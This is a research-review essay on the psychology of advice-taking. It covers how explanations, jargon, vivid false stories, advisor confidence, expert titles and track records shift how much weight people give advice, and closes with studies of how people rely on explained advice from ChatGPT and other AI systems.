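Hardly anyone in the 2014 experiments gave up a correct answer because of a bad argument. In the financial experiment, by contrast, listeners who had the correct answer and met a speaker with a wrong one switched to the wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time, whether or not the speaker gave an explanation. A reasoning problem contains everything a person needs to test an argument about it, which isn't true of most questions on which people want advice. Patients, for example, need doctors largely because they can't check each step of a doctor's reasoning themselves.

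### Jargon, mechanisms and false stories

Someone who can't check an explanation may mistake unfamiliar words for substance. Cruz and Lombrozo (2025), in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, tested this in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One topic was why some candy sparks when crushed. A circular explanation was just that crushing the candy can result in visible light. Another version added that "charged leptons collide" and that the light takes the form of electromagnetic waves, which doesn't help most readers understand the cause.

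In the first experiment, circular explanations got an average satisfaction rating of 2.8 without jargon and 3.5 with it. Another group rated complete explanations in plain language, which described each step from cause to effect, at 4.4. Adding jargon to circular explanations therefore closed about two-fifths of the satisfaction gap between them and the complete ones.

Adding jargon to the complete explanations didn't make them more satisfying, and replacing plain words with it made them less so. Jargon never made an explanation easier to understand and usually made it harder. Cruz and Lombrozo argue that readers notice that a circular explanation is missing something and assume that the technical term supplies it. Even made-up terms such as "dryholysis" had this effect. Jargon made the source seem more expert for both circular and complete explanations, so an impression of expertise can't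 explain why jargon affected satisfaction differently for the two.

Cruz and Lombrozo's participants mostly rated explanations and did not decide whether to follow advice. Their experiments show that people can recognize a bad explanation and that jargon makes this harder, but not how often jargon leads to a wrong decision.

An explanation can also make a claim more believable without adding evidence for it. *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim* (Tešić and Hahn, 2023) gives the example of a scientist who suggests that cows produce more milk when they listen to classical music. If she adds that music relaxes cows and that relaxed cows produce more milk, the claim sounds more plausible, even though she has reported no measurements.

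In their experiments, explanations raised people's confidence in a claim, partly by making the explainer seem more reliable. The researchers then varied how reliable the explainer was. In the last of five experiments, an explanation raised confidence more when the explainer was unreliable than when reliable.

This may be sensible. People already tend to believe a reliable source, so an explanation can't add much, whereas an unreliable source has to give them something they can judge on its merits. But unreliable sources are wrong more often. Unless their explanations of false claims are visibly worse than their explanations of true ones, explanations will raise belief most in the claims that are least likely to be true. Tešić and Hahn measured confidence in claims, not whether people accepted the true ones and rejected the false ones, so their results fit both possibilities.

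An explanation may also affect how people judge an advisor's other claims. Tešić and Hahn cite a 2016 study by Wilkenfeld, Plunkett and Lombrozo, who found that people were more willing to defer to someone on related questions if that person had given a more detailed explanation. This is a good way to choose an advisor if the detail reflects knowledge, but otherwise one impressive explanation can lead people to trust a series of later answers without good reason.

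In all these cases, the explanation might have told people something useful. Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann (2026) ruled this out in *Learning From False Stories*. They asked 1,500 people to estimate what share of analysts had rated a fictional company positively, starting from 50%. Participants then learned whether one analyst thought the company was good or bad. For some companies they saw only the analyst's opinion, and for others they also got a story, such as a paragraph praising the company's leadership.

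Participants did not know at first whether the verdict was about this company or another one. For half the companies, the experimenters then revealed that it was about another company. The verdict and any story with it were now irrelevant, so the estimate should have gone back to 50%. Instead, it stayed 1.3 percentage points away in the direction of the verdict after a bare verdict, and 4.2 points away after a verdict with a story.

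In four variations of the experiment, the verdict alone still shifted participants' estimates by about 1 point or less, while the story shifted them by 2 to 4 points. In one of these variations, the story shifted estimates by 3.5 points even though participants knew the information was irrelevant before they saw it. Participants were also more confident in their estimates after a false story than after a false verdict alone. About a third of the story's extra influence appeared among participants who said it had not affected them.

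Musolff and colleagues think that a vivid story makes people imagine a good or bad company, and that this image stays with them after the correction. In support of this, they found that more neutral stories did not have a significantly larger lasting effect than the verdict alone. The difference was 0.9 points, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way, so neutral stories may also have some lasting influence.

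The 3-point effect is small, but it appeared even though the stories gave no information about the right answer and the experimenters had plainly told participants so. People who hear a bad argument for a wrong answer usually get no such warning.

### When reasons mostly add influence

The speakers in the financial experiment earned money when listeners got the answer right, which may largely explain why rich explanations were a valid cue. Speakers who didn't know the answer had good reason to admit it, and at least one did, and apologised. But someone who sells funds on commission has a strong incentive to give a detailed explanation whether or not the fund is good.

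Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between an explanation's richness and its truth could weaken or reverse when speakers want to persuade, and note that conspiracy theories often come with very rich explanations. They also cite Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), whose participants failed to detect lies in videos of people paid to invent a news story.

Explanations added about 13 points to discrimination in the financial experiment. By a rough calculation, about 8 of those points came from correct answers having richer explanations than wrong ones, and 5 came from everything else. If the explanations had been equally rich, the gain would therefore have been about 5 points. If the explanations for wrong answers had been richer by the same 0.76 standard deviations, and listeners had responded to richness as before, the 8 points would have become a loss, and listeners would have discriminated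 about 3 points worse than those who heard no reasons.

A persuader can't produce a sound argument for the wrong answer to a sum, so reasons help people tell good advice from bad when they can check the reasons themselves. When they can't, reasons still help if knowledgeable advisors explain themselves better than ignorant ones and nobody has a motive to fake a good explanation. Otherwise, reasons mostly make the advice more influential. That is a concern with advisors that can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a medical AI's explanations made students' diagnoses more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

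People who can't check an explanation can still test how much they have learned from it. Cruz and Lombrozo asked readers a follow-up question that they could answer only if the explanation they had read was complete. After readers tried to answer it, jargon did less to make circular explanations satisfying. In another experiment, after readers tried to explain the phenomenon themselves, their ratings of circular explanations with jargon fell, while their ratings of those without jargon rose slightly. The listeners in the financial experiment couldn't question the speaker because they heard only a recording of about half a minute.

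## Does a confident advisor get followed even when wrong?

People who can't judge an advisor's reasons can still use the confidence heuristic, which means treating how sure the advisor seems as a sign of knowledge. Listeners in the financial experiment showed no sign of doing this when they saw a speaker's confidence as a number, but researchers who made advisors differ more sharply in confidence have found that the heuristic can have a large effect.

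### Why confidence can be worth following

Thomas and McFadyen introduced the heuristic in 1995 as an idea in game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what several people do. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) explains it with two friends, Ava and Ben, who have to choose between two restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both and much preferred one of them, while Ben knows nothing about either. Both want the better meal, but they would rather eat together at the worse restaurant than eat apart. Ava will probably sound more confident than Ben, so he does well to go with her choice even if she never mentions her sister.

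In their model, Thomas and McFadyen assumed that people express confidence in proportion to the strength of their information, and that listeners find confident statements more persuasive. They showed mathematically that two people who behave this way reach the best joint decision when they want the same outcome but know different things. The shared interest gives Ava a reason not to exaggerate, because she would have to eat the bad meal too. A used-car dealer who promises that a car is good for another five years may know far more than the customer, but he profits from the sale whatever happens to the car, so his confidence should count for little.

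Pulford and colleagues tested whether knowing more makes people more confident, and whether that confidence makes them more persuasive. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to pick a culprit from nine photographs. Each student had a computer-generated likeness of the kind police make from a witness's description, but usually only one of the two likenesses closely resembled the culprit. The partners could talk for up to two minutes without showing each other their likenesses. Each earned 40p if both chose the culprit, 20p if both chose the same innocent person, and nothing if they chose different people.

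In the other two experiments, with 82 and 78 participants, partners had to decide which of two geometric shapes was closer in size to a target. One partner's target was close in size to one of the shapes, while the other partner's was midway in size between the two.

In a pilot study, people working alone chose the right shape 90.5% of the time with the strong evidence and 53% with the weak evidence. A pair that tossed a coin to decide whose answer to use would have been right about 72% of the time. The real pairs agreed on the right shape in 86% of trials in the second experiment and 85% in the third, so they were good at working out who knew more. They did less well with faces, agreeing on the culprit in 61% of trials, but that was still better than the 40% or so expected from a coin toss.

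Pairs managed this with very little conversation. One exchange about a shape consisted of "A?", "A" and "Yeah". In the third experiment, half the pairs used instant messaging instead of talking face to face, which made no significant difference. Who suggested an answer first does seem to have mattered, and the partner with strong evidence went first in 73% of trials. But people can also speak first when their evidence is weak, and participants who often went first tended to prevail even then, as did those with more dominant personalities.

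These experiments varied people's evidence but didn't manipulate their confidence separately, so the more confident partner was usually better informed. The payments also gave people a reason to go along with a partner they doubted, because agreeing on a wrong answer still earned 20p. The results show that following confidence works when it reflects knowledge, but they don't show what people do when a partner's confidence doesn't reflect knowledge.

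A 2005 experiment by Van Swol and Sniezek has a similar limitation. They tested five factors that might lead a judge to adopt an expert's answer: the judge's trust in the advisor, the advisor's confidence, the advisor's accuracy, whether the two already knew each other, and whether the judge could set the advisor's pay. Confidence was the only significant predictor. But Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, point out that in experiments of this kind the confident advisors were often the accurate ones too. A judge who can't see whether an answer is correct may then be right to go by confidence. Accuracy may also explain nothing further once a statistical analysis includes confidence, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that judges ignored accuracy.

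### Two advisors with the same record

To separate confidence from accuracy, an experimenter has to write the advice. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, did this in three experiments. College students read two fictional financial advisors' estimates of the probability that various stocks would rise. One advisor was reasonably well calibrated, meaning his stated probabilities roughly matched how often he was right. The other was overconfident. According to Sah and colleagues, both advisors predicted the same direction for each stock, but the overconfident one said 80% when the better-calibrated one said 65%. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks.

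Students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in all three experiments described in Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. Two-thirds would rather have hired him. In the second and third experiments, his confidence made him seem more knowledgeable, and in the third it also affected how many correct predictions students thought he had made.

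An example shows the problem with this preference. Suppose two advisors answer the same ten questions and each gets seven right. One always says he is 70% sure, and the other always says 90%. A common way to grade such statements is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Lower scores are better.

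| | Says 70% | Says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for each correct answer | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Penalty for each wrong answer | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| Brier score over ten questions | 0.21 | 0.25 |

If an advisor is right at a rate r and always states a probability s, his score is

Brier score = r × (1 − r) + (s − r)²

The first part depends only on how often the advisor is right, and it is 0.21 for both advisors. The second part measures poor calibration, and it is zero for the first advisor and 0.04 for the second. The second advisor's total is therefore 0.25, the same as that of someone who says "50%" every time, so his probability statements are no better than admitting complete ignorance.

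The table may also explain why people like him anyway. He has the lower penalty on seven of the ten questions, but his penalties on the other three are large enough to make his total higher. A client who compares the advisors after each question, without adding up the penalties, will side with the overconfident one most of the time. Sah and colleagues suggest that something like this happened in Price and Stone's experiments. Price and Stone suggested that students may have preferred extreme judgments because they were easier to tell apart.

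Because the two advisors give identical answers, hiring the overconfident one hurts a client only when she has to weigh his advice against something else, such as her own judgment. Suppose each question has two options, she is right 80% of the time on her own, and her mistakes are unrelated to the advisor's. If she knows that he is right 70% of the time, she should keep her own answer whenever they disagree. If she believes his claim to be right 90% of the time, she should switch to his answer each time, and her accuracy falls from 80% to 70%.

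Price and Stone's students only compared two advisors, so the experiments show that overconfidence helps an advisor win clients, but not necessarily that it gets those clients to follow bad advice.

### When people can see the mistakes

The rival view is the calibration hypothesis, which says that overconfidence backfires once people see the advisor's errors. Sah and colleagues trace it to studies by Tenney and others in 2007 and 2008, in which people read hypothetical eyewitness testimony. Learning of an error greatly reduced a confident witness's credibility, but reduced a hesitant witness's much less. On this account, people presume that a confident person has good reason to be confident until they get evidence otherwise. The two views make different predictions only when the advisor's record is available.

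Sah and colleagues varied advisors' confidence and accuracy in a study of 184 people, mostly students, who estimated weights from photographs of heads and shoulders. Participants made a first estimate, received advice such as "Your advisor is 65% confident that the person's weight is between 90–99 lbs", and could then revise their estimate. The experimenters had invented the advisors, whose confidence averaged either 95% or 30%, and who were either right about the first five photographs or wrong about all of them by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For five more, they received advice without a confidence rating and did not learn the true weight.

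Afterwards they rated the advisor's credibility on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the average ratings.

| Advisor | Confident | Unconfident |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Inaccurate | 2.23 | 2.84 |

Confidence helped the advisors who were right and hurt those who were wrong, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. The weight of advice told a simpler story. It was 0.84 for accurate advisors and 0.54 for inaccurate ones, and confidence made no significant difference. (The weight for inaccurate advisors may be somewhat too high, because the formula in this study ignored direction and counted a move away from the advice as influence.)

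The second experiment, with 377 participants and five photographs, varied whether people could find out how accurate the advisor was. Some got this information free, some got none, and others could buy it for one lottery ticket per photograph. A good estimate earned at most two tickets. The next table shows the mean weight of advice.

| Feedback | Confident advisor | Unconfident advisor | Accurate advisor | Inaccurate advisor |
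|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| For a price | 0.77 | 0.54 | no significant difference | no significant difference |

People who got free feedback were influenced more by accurate advisors, and the difference due to confidence could easily be chance. Without feedback, people were influenced more by confident advisors, and a confident advisor who was wrong about every photograph had about as much influence as one who was always right. People who had to pay for feedback behaved much like those who had none.

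It can be reasonable to follow a confident stranger when there is nothing else to go on, especially since participants had been told that the advisors had seen full-body photographs. But participants were less cautious than their credibility ratings alone would suggest. Without feedback, they rated the credibility of a confident, accurate advisor at 3.54, compared with 4.41 when feedback confirmed that he was accurate, yet they gave his advice about the same weight either way (0.89 and 0.84).

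Confidence also discouraged people from checking. Of those who could buy feedback, 53% did so at least once when the advisor was unconfident, compared with 35% when he was confident. Checking less is reasonable if people presume the advisor is well calibrated, because someone who is 95% sure should rarely be wrong. But it also means that confident advisors, whose errors would do the most damage, are the least likely to be found out. People who never bought feedback gave confident advice a weight of 0.83 and unconfident advice a weight of 0.42. Confidence made no difference among those who bought it, but people chose whether to buy, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

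Sah and colleagues' results reconcile the two hypotheses fairly well. People use evidence about accuracy when it is clear and free, and otherwise rely on confidence. Price and Stone's students, however, preferred the overconfident advisor even though they saw how the stocks had done. Sah and colleagues note that these students had no apparent financial incentive to pay attention, and that the two advisors were right equally often and differed in confidence by only 15 percentage points.

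How far an advisor's confidence exceeds his accuracy probably matters a lot outside the laboratory. It is easy to catch an advisor who is 95% sure and wrong five times in a row. But an advisor who claims 90% and is really right 70% of the time has a 53% chance of getting at least four of his first five answers right, and a client who sees four correct answers out of five has little reason to doubt him. Ordinary overconfidence can therefore stay hidden for a long time, even when the client gets clear feedback on each answer. Many advisors don't face such feedback. Sah and colleagues mention political candidates and management consultants, whose predictions are often too vague to check or take too long to come true.

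### Uncertain advice that people don't mind

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) found that an honest advisor can admit doubt without necessarily losing influence. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people forecast uncertain events after receiving advice, then either rated the advice or chose between two advisors.

The experiments separated the advisor's confidence in himself from the certainty of his forecast. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives some of the wording used for baseball and basketball games. An advisor could say flatly that the Chicago Cubs would win, or show less confidence by beginning with "I am not sure, but I think". He could also put the uncertainty in the forecast itself, by saying that the Cubs had a 57% chance of winning, that they were "more likely" to win, or that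 the two teams in a basketball game would score between 197 and 217 points in total.

People thought less of advisors who said they were not sure, but not of those who gave probabilities or ranges. When choosing between two advisors, they were more likely to pick the one whose forecast was uncertain. The one exception was "probably", which people disliked hearing from an otherwise confident advisor. So advisors can say that the future is uncertain without losing respect, as long as they don't sound unsure of their own competence.

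Ratings of advisors predict behaviour poorly, as Sah and colleagues' second experiment showed. In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice …* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons therefore measured whether people followed the advice. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people made their own forecasts, mostly of sports results, and then saw a best guess from a statistical model or, in two studies, a human advisor. Some saw only the guess, for example that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others also read that there was a 75% chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's for a possible bonus.

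In all but one study, people were more likely to follow advice that came with a range, though the difference wasn't always statistically significant. Gaertig and Simmons suggest that a range makes the advisor more believable, and that people whose own guess falls outside it take this as a warning that they may be wrong. The effect did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad, so ranges don't seem to help people tell the two apart.

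These findings don't necessarily contradict those of Sah and colleagues, whose unconfident advisors also gave a number but had less influence than confident ones when there was no feedback. The two teams varied different things. Sah's advisors always named a range of ten pounds and differed in how sure they were of it, while Gaertig and Simmons's advisor gave a wide range and was quite sure that it contained the answer. An advisor can express the same knowledge either way. If an advisor's errors follow a bell curve, being 30% sure that someone weighs between 150 and 160 pounds is equivalent to being 90% sure that the person weighs between about 134 and 176. The second statement sounds far more competent, although both are equally honest.

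Some people even count high confidence against an advisor. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. People who did badly on it took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence, unless a forecaster could reasonably be certain in that situation. The effects appeared in financial advice, product performance and sports.

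Price and Stone's third experiment suggested that students who enjoy thinking had a stronger preference for the overconfident advisor. This need not contradict the result above, because the Cognitive Reflection Test measures whether people question their first impressions, and someone can enjoy thinking without doing that.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors seem more expert when their confidence varies from one prediction to the next. An advisor could even gain by lowering his average confidence if he also varied it more. Varying confidence is in one respect a better cue to expertise than high confidence, because a knowledgeable advisor should be surer of some predictions than others. But an ignorant advisor could vary his confidence at random.

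### Why advisors exaggerate

Even if people can accept honest uncertainty, many advisors claim more certainty than they have, perhaps because clients reward them for it. In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) ran experiments in which advisors tried to sell their advice. Advisors were overconfident whether they competed for customers or were each paired with one, and their overconfidence helped them sell. Competition made them more overconfident, even in a third experiment where some advisors were better than others. Radzevick and Moore therefore see a market in advice as part of the problem. Advisors have a reason to sound surer than their competitors, and customers who can't check the answers have no way to reward an advisor who doesn't exaggerate.

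People also overstate or understate their confidence when it suits them. In experiments by Charness, Rustichini and van de Ven (2013), participants told each other how confident they were about their scores on an IQ test before a contest that the higher scorer would win. Men exaggerated their confidence when they had an incentive to scare off an opponent, and both men and women played it down when they had an incentive to lure one in. The participants were rivals rather than advisors, but the result shows how easily stated confidence stops reflecting what people know when their interests diverge.

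If advisors exaggerate their confidence because it works, they should stop when it no longer does. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, tested this in four experiments and a survey of professional advisors, comparing people who gave their judgments to someone else with people who made the same kind of judgment in private. In the first experiment, advisors made repeated judgments and received noisy feedback that they would earn less by being overconfident than by being well calibrated.

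The advisors were still more overconfident than the private decision-makers. Van Zant found that they expressed more confidence than they privately felt when they had reason to think about others judging their competence and stood to gain from looking competent. They were neither deceiving themselves nor sincerely trying to help by sounding sure. He argues that displaying confidence helps people so often in ordinary life that they keep doing it where it doesn't help, partly because other people's reactions vary too much for them to learn otherwise.

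This makes overconfidence harder to reduce than the market explanation implies. In principle, a client could pay advisors by their Brier scores, since an advisor who states any probability other than the one he believes can expect a worse score. But an advisor who mainly wants to look competent may overstate his confidence anyway and accept lower pay. Van Zant's findings suggest that organizations should try to weaken that motive as well as penalize confident mistakes.

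## Does being called an expert add weight that the advice has not earned?

A title is harder to fake than confidence because a university or an employer usually has to grant it, so people have some reason to rely on it when they can't judge the advice itself. Titles, ranks and track records are expertise cues, meaning information that suggests how good an advisor is. Experimenters can attach the label "expert", "novice" or "AI" to the same numerical advice and measure how much weight the label alone adds.

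### How much the description matters

*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 346 results from 129 data sets with 17,296 participants, all from experiments with numerical estimates. On average, judges moved their estimates 39% of the way toward the advice. The researchers sorted the results by how the experimenters had described the advisor. Descriptions that suggested high quality included advice from an "expert", but also advice that averaged several people's estimates. A neutral advisor was typically just another participant, and a low-quality one was typically a novice.

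The table gives the mean weight of advice for each description, before and after a correction for publication bias, which arises when studies with striking results are more likely to be published. The last column uses Bednarik and Schultze's formula for the best weight to calculate how inaccurate the advisor would have to be, compared with the judge, for the uncorrected weight to be the best one.

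| Description suggests | Weight of advice | Corrected weight | Advisor's error variance that would justify the uncorrected weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 0.32 | 0.29 | 2.1 times the judge's |
| Neutral | 0.37 | 0.36 | 1.7 times the judge's |
| High quality | 0.48 | 0.41 | 1.1 times the judge's |

Judges respond to how an advisor is described, but only within a narrow range. On average, they treat even a high-quality advisor as slightly less accurate than themselves. An expert whose typical error is half the judge's should get a weight of 0.80, and a novice whose typical error is twice the judge's should get 0.20. Those weights differ by 0.60, but the weights judges actually gave differed by only 0.16.

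Bailey and colleagues note that a weight of 48% is close to the rational 50%, but concede that a high-quality advisor may deserve more. Most experts in these experiments probably got too little weight, despite their title.

The weight judges give low-quality advisors does less harm than it might seem to. Under the formula's assumptions, moving 32% of the way to the advice still reduces a judge's error unless the advisor's error variance is more than about five times her own. The advisor's typical error would have to be more than about 2.3 times as large as hers, and many novices are more accurate than that.

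Whether judges also respond to the actual accuracy of advice is less clear than Bailey and colleagues suggest. Accuracy predicted the weight of advice when they tested it alone. But they could classify only 35% of the results by accuracy, so they left it out of the model that tested several predictors together. That model included how the advisor was described, whether the question had an objectively correct answer, and whether judges earned money for being accurate. Only the advisor's description had an effect of its own.

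Bailey and colleagues nevertheless write in their discussion that perceived accuracy uniquely predicted advice-taking and actual accuracy did not. Their analysis can't support the claim about actual accuracy, because it never tested perceived and actual accuracy against each other. They also had too little data to include the advisor's confidence, trustworthiness or likability.

When judges knew nothing useful about the advisor, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 if the question had a correct answer and 0.55 if it was more subjective or uncertain, such as a sales forecast. That difference is larger than the one between low-quality and high-quality advisors. Most of the data sets used only one kind of description of the advisor, so differences between tasks could distort the comparison between descriptions.

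### Why people use advice from poor sources

Politeness may be one reason judges take some advice from advisors they know are novices. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, gave people a low, medium or high level of training on a task, then tested them without feedback but with advice. Everyone took more advice from advisors more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the gap in experience, which is what people should do if they want to be accurate. But even the most experienced judges took some advice from novices, which Harvey and Fischer attributed to a reluctance to reject help completely.

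Treffenstädt (2017), in *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems*, reasons that judges give advice at least token weight because an advisor who is ignored may not offer advice again. Treffenstädt also cites Sniezek, Schrah and Dalal (2004), who argued that judge and advisor enter a "psychological contract", an unspoken set of mutual obligations. The most obvious way for a judge to meet hers is to take the advice. Sniezek and colleagues used real participants as advisors, whereas in many other experiments, including Harvey and Fischer's, judges see only advice that a computer generated or that someone gave in an earlier study.

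Politeness can't explain why people also give weight to random numbers, since there is no adviser to offend. Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, attribute the use of worthless advice to anchoring, the tendency of a recently considered number to pull a later estimate towards it. This pull remained after their analysis accounted for any deliberate use of the advice.

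Schultze's (2010) dissertation, *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, suggests how this works. Suppose a judge thinks a river is 2,500 kilometres long and then sees the number 4,000. She briefly considers whether 4,000 could be right, and facts that fit a long river come to mind, for example that it crosses several countries. These facts are still on her mind when she answers again, so her estimate rises even though she never trusted the number. The dissertation also found that some of the effect came simply from judges overrating how valid the numbers were.

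In *Advice taking under uncertainty* (Hütter and Fiedler, 2019), people gave the same information more weight when it was presented as advice than when it was presented as an arbitrary number, though the arbitrary number still shifted their answers. How much they used the information was related to their confidence only when it was presented as advice, which suggests that they didn't consider the arbitrary number informative.

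Anchoring could therefore account for part of the weight that poor advisors get, but it is less useful for explaining why experts get so little more. Schultze and colleagues found that the shift due to anchoring doesn't depend on the quality of the advice, so anchoring should raise the weight of experts and novices alike and leave the difference between them roughly unchanged. The narrow range must have some other cause. Judges may overrate themselves, or they may reasonably doubt that they can learn much about an advisor from an experimenter's one-word label.

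### Titles and track records

To find out what being called an expert adds, an experimenter has to keep the advice the same. Önkal, Gönül and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating expert advice in forecasting*, did this with business students in Turkey. The students saw graphs of real but unnamed stocks, forecast each stock's next weekly price, received a forecast from someone else and could then revise their own.

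In one experiment, 93 students received identical forecasts. For some of them, a label attributed the forecasts to "a well-known financial analyst with extensive knowledge of stock price forecasting". For others it named a taxi driver as the source, and a third group saw no label. (The taxi driver was less absurd than he sounds, because Turkish taxi drivers often talk about the economy with their passengers.)

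In another experiment, with 107 students, the forecasts had no label, but some students first saw 12 earlier forecasts from the same source next to the actual prices. Some of them saw a good record, off by 3% on average, and others saw a bad one, off by 15%. Every student then received the same new forecasts, which were off by 9%, and never learned how accurate these were. The next table shows the mean weight of advice in both experiments.

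| What students knew about the source | Favourable | Nothing | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title (analyst or taxi driver) | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Track record (good or bad) | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Students gave the analyst's advice about twice as much weight as the taxi driver's, although the numbers were the same. Most of this difference came from students giving the taxi driver's advice less weight than advice with no label. The analyst's title added only 7 points compared with no label, which could easily be due to chance. With about 30 students in each group, the experiment was likely to detect only a large effect, of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so the title may still have added a little weight.

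Önkal and colleagues suggest that people presume what they hear is true until they have a reason to doubt it. In line with this, students rated the unlabelled source (4.2 on a seven-point scale) almost as highly as the analyst (4.7), and the taxi driver well below both (3.2).

Track records showed the opposite pattern. A good record increased the weight students gave the advice by 24 points compared with no record, and a bad one did not reduce it. This contrast does not support strong conclusions, though, because students who knew nothing about the source gave its advice a weight of 0.40 in the title experiment and 0.18 in the record experiment. That 22-point difference is almost as large as the effect of the title or the record. One possible reason for it is that students in the record experiment trusted their own reading of the graphs more, because they had already studied 12 stocks and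 their outcomes without advice.

The effect of the record also depends on how weight is measured. Önkal and colleagues calculated a second measure that ignores direction, and on it the three groups in the record experiment did not differ significantly. The difference between the analyst and the taxi driver appeared on both measures.

The extra weight that a title brings can help or hurt. Suppose the forecasts are as accurate as a student's own and the errors are independent. A student who gives them the analyst's weight of 0.47 removes 50% of her error variance, while one who gives them the taxi driver's 0.24 removes 36%. If the forecasts' error variance is three times hers, the same weights remove 6% and 25%, so she does better if she thinks they come from a taxi driver. The title made students accept the same advice more, but the experiment had no separate sets of good and bad forecasts,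 so it could not test whether the title also affected how well students told them apart.

Outside the laboratory, people often know both an advisor's title and something about his record. Önkal and colleagues discuss the "seer-sucker" theory, which Armstrong proposed in 1980 after observing that people pay large sums for experts' forecasts even when the experts are inaccurate. In its strong form, the theory predicts that people follow an advisor with an expert title regardless of his record.

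Two further experiments combined title and track record, so that a taxi driver could have an excellent record and an analyst a terrible one. Students tended to give a good record more weight than the title, while professionals took account of both. Neither result fits the strong form of the theory, but these participants had unusually clear evidence. The software plotted each past forecast next to the actual price and then summarized the source's performance, which few financial advisors do for their clients.

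A short record can also mislead more than a title. If 100 people predict by coin toss whether a stock will rise, about three will be right five times in a row. A title may rest on years of training and selection, though often for a different task from the one the client wants advice on. Rank can also change how people read an advisor's reasons. Students in Tzioti's study gave weight to a senior manager's gut feeling about a snack but none to a junior manager's.

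### How reputations change

People judge an advisor quickly and then revise that judgment unevenly. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. They concluded that a good reputation may be easier for an advisor to lose than to gain.

As Bailey and colleagues explain the idea, people mind the risk of bad advice more than they value the chance of good advice, so they treat an average advisor much like a bad one. This asymmetry need not be a bias. A rational judge could show it too, because if good advisors are seldom wrong, one error is much stronger evidence than one success. Suppose good advisors are right 90% of the time and poor ones 50% of the time, and a judge thinks a new advisor is equally likely to be good or poor. By Bayes' rule, one correct answer should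 raise her probability that he is good from 50% to 64%, while one wrong answer should lower it to 17%. After a wrong answer, he needs three correct answers in a row to bring it back above 50%.

There is little reason to extend the asymmetry from advisors' track records to their titles. Bailey and colleagues think it applies to descriptions of advisors because they found no difference between the weights for low-quality and neutral advisors (0.32 and 0.37). But the two did differ in their own combined model (p = .037). After correction for publication bias, the gap between low-quality and neutral advisors (7 points) is also slightly larger than the gap between neutral and high-quality ones (5 points). And in the experiment with the analyst and the taxi driver, students treated the unlabelled source more like the analyst than the taxi driver.

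### Expertise, honesty and price

An expert's knowledge helps a judge only if the expert is willing to share it honestly. Replacing the taxi driver with an analyst raised the weight of advice by 0.23. In *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, removing the suspicion that an advisor might mislead raised it by 0.19, even for advice that people rated as honest. In Sah and colleagues' second experiment, people gave a confident advisor 0.33 more weight than an unconfident one when there was no feedback.

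These figures can't be used to rank the three cues by importance, because the size of each effect depends on how different the experimenter made the two advisors. Comparing a junior analyst with a senior one would probably have produced a smaller effect than comparing an analyst with a taxi driver. A fair comparison has to vary several cues within the same experiment. Haran and Shalvi (2020), whose study is in Bailey and colleagues' meta-analysis, compared honesty with knowledge and concluded that honest advice is more persuasive than highly informed advice.

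People also use paid advice more than free advice of the same quality, as Häusser and colleagues (2016) note in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking*. Price is a valid sign of expertise if better advisors charge more, and people may assume this even in experiments where it is false. Or they may want to get something for their money, even if they don't think the advice is any better.

People may also follow an expert to share the blame if things go wrong. The experienced judges in *Taking advice* took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments as on others, and Harvey and Fischer concluded that the judges were sharing responsibility where mistakes would be serious. A manager who follows a famous consultant gets the same protection from blame, which depends more on the consultant's reputation than on his accuracy.

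## Do reasons given by an AI work like reasons given by a person?

An AI has no job title, and few of its users have seen its track record, but it can always give reasons. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will write a paragraph supporting almost any answer. Other AI systems give simpler explanations, such as highlighted words in a text or a list of the factors that most influenced a prediction. Researchers usually judge explanations by their effect on reliance, which is whether people follow the AI's advice in actual decisions, not whether they say they trust it.

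### Explained advice from ChatGPT

Rebholz, Koop and Hütter's *Conversational User Interfaces* (2024) stayed closest to the design of the experiments with human advisors. In the study, 472 university students answered ten Fermi problems, questions that call for a rough calculation, such as how many soccer pitches it would take to hold everyone in Germany. The advice was an answer that ChatGPT had generated beforehand. The researchers varied whether the advice came with an explanation and whether students could interact with the program by pressing a button for more information.

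Rebholz and colleagues found that explanations and interactivity each increased the weight people gave to AI advice. Georgiev found that human advisors' reasons made no significant difference when people estimated the dates of historical events. But Rebholz and colleagues had four times as many participants, so they were more likely to detect a modest effect.

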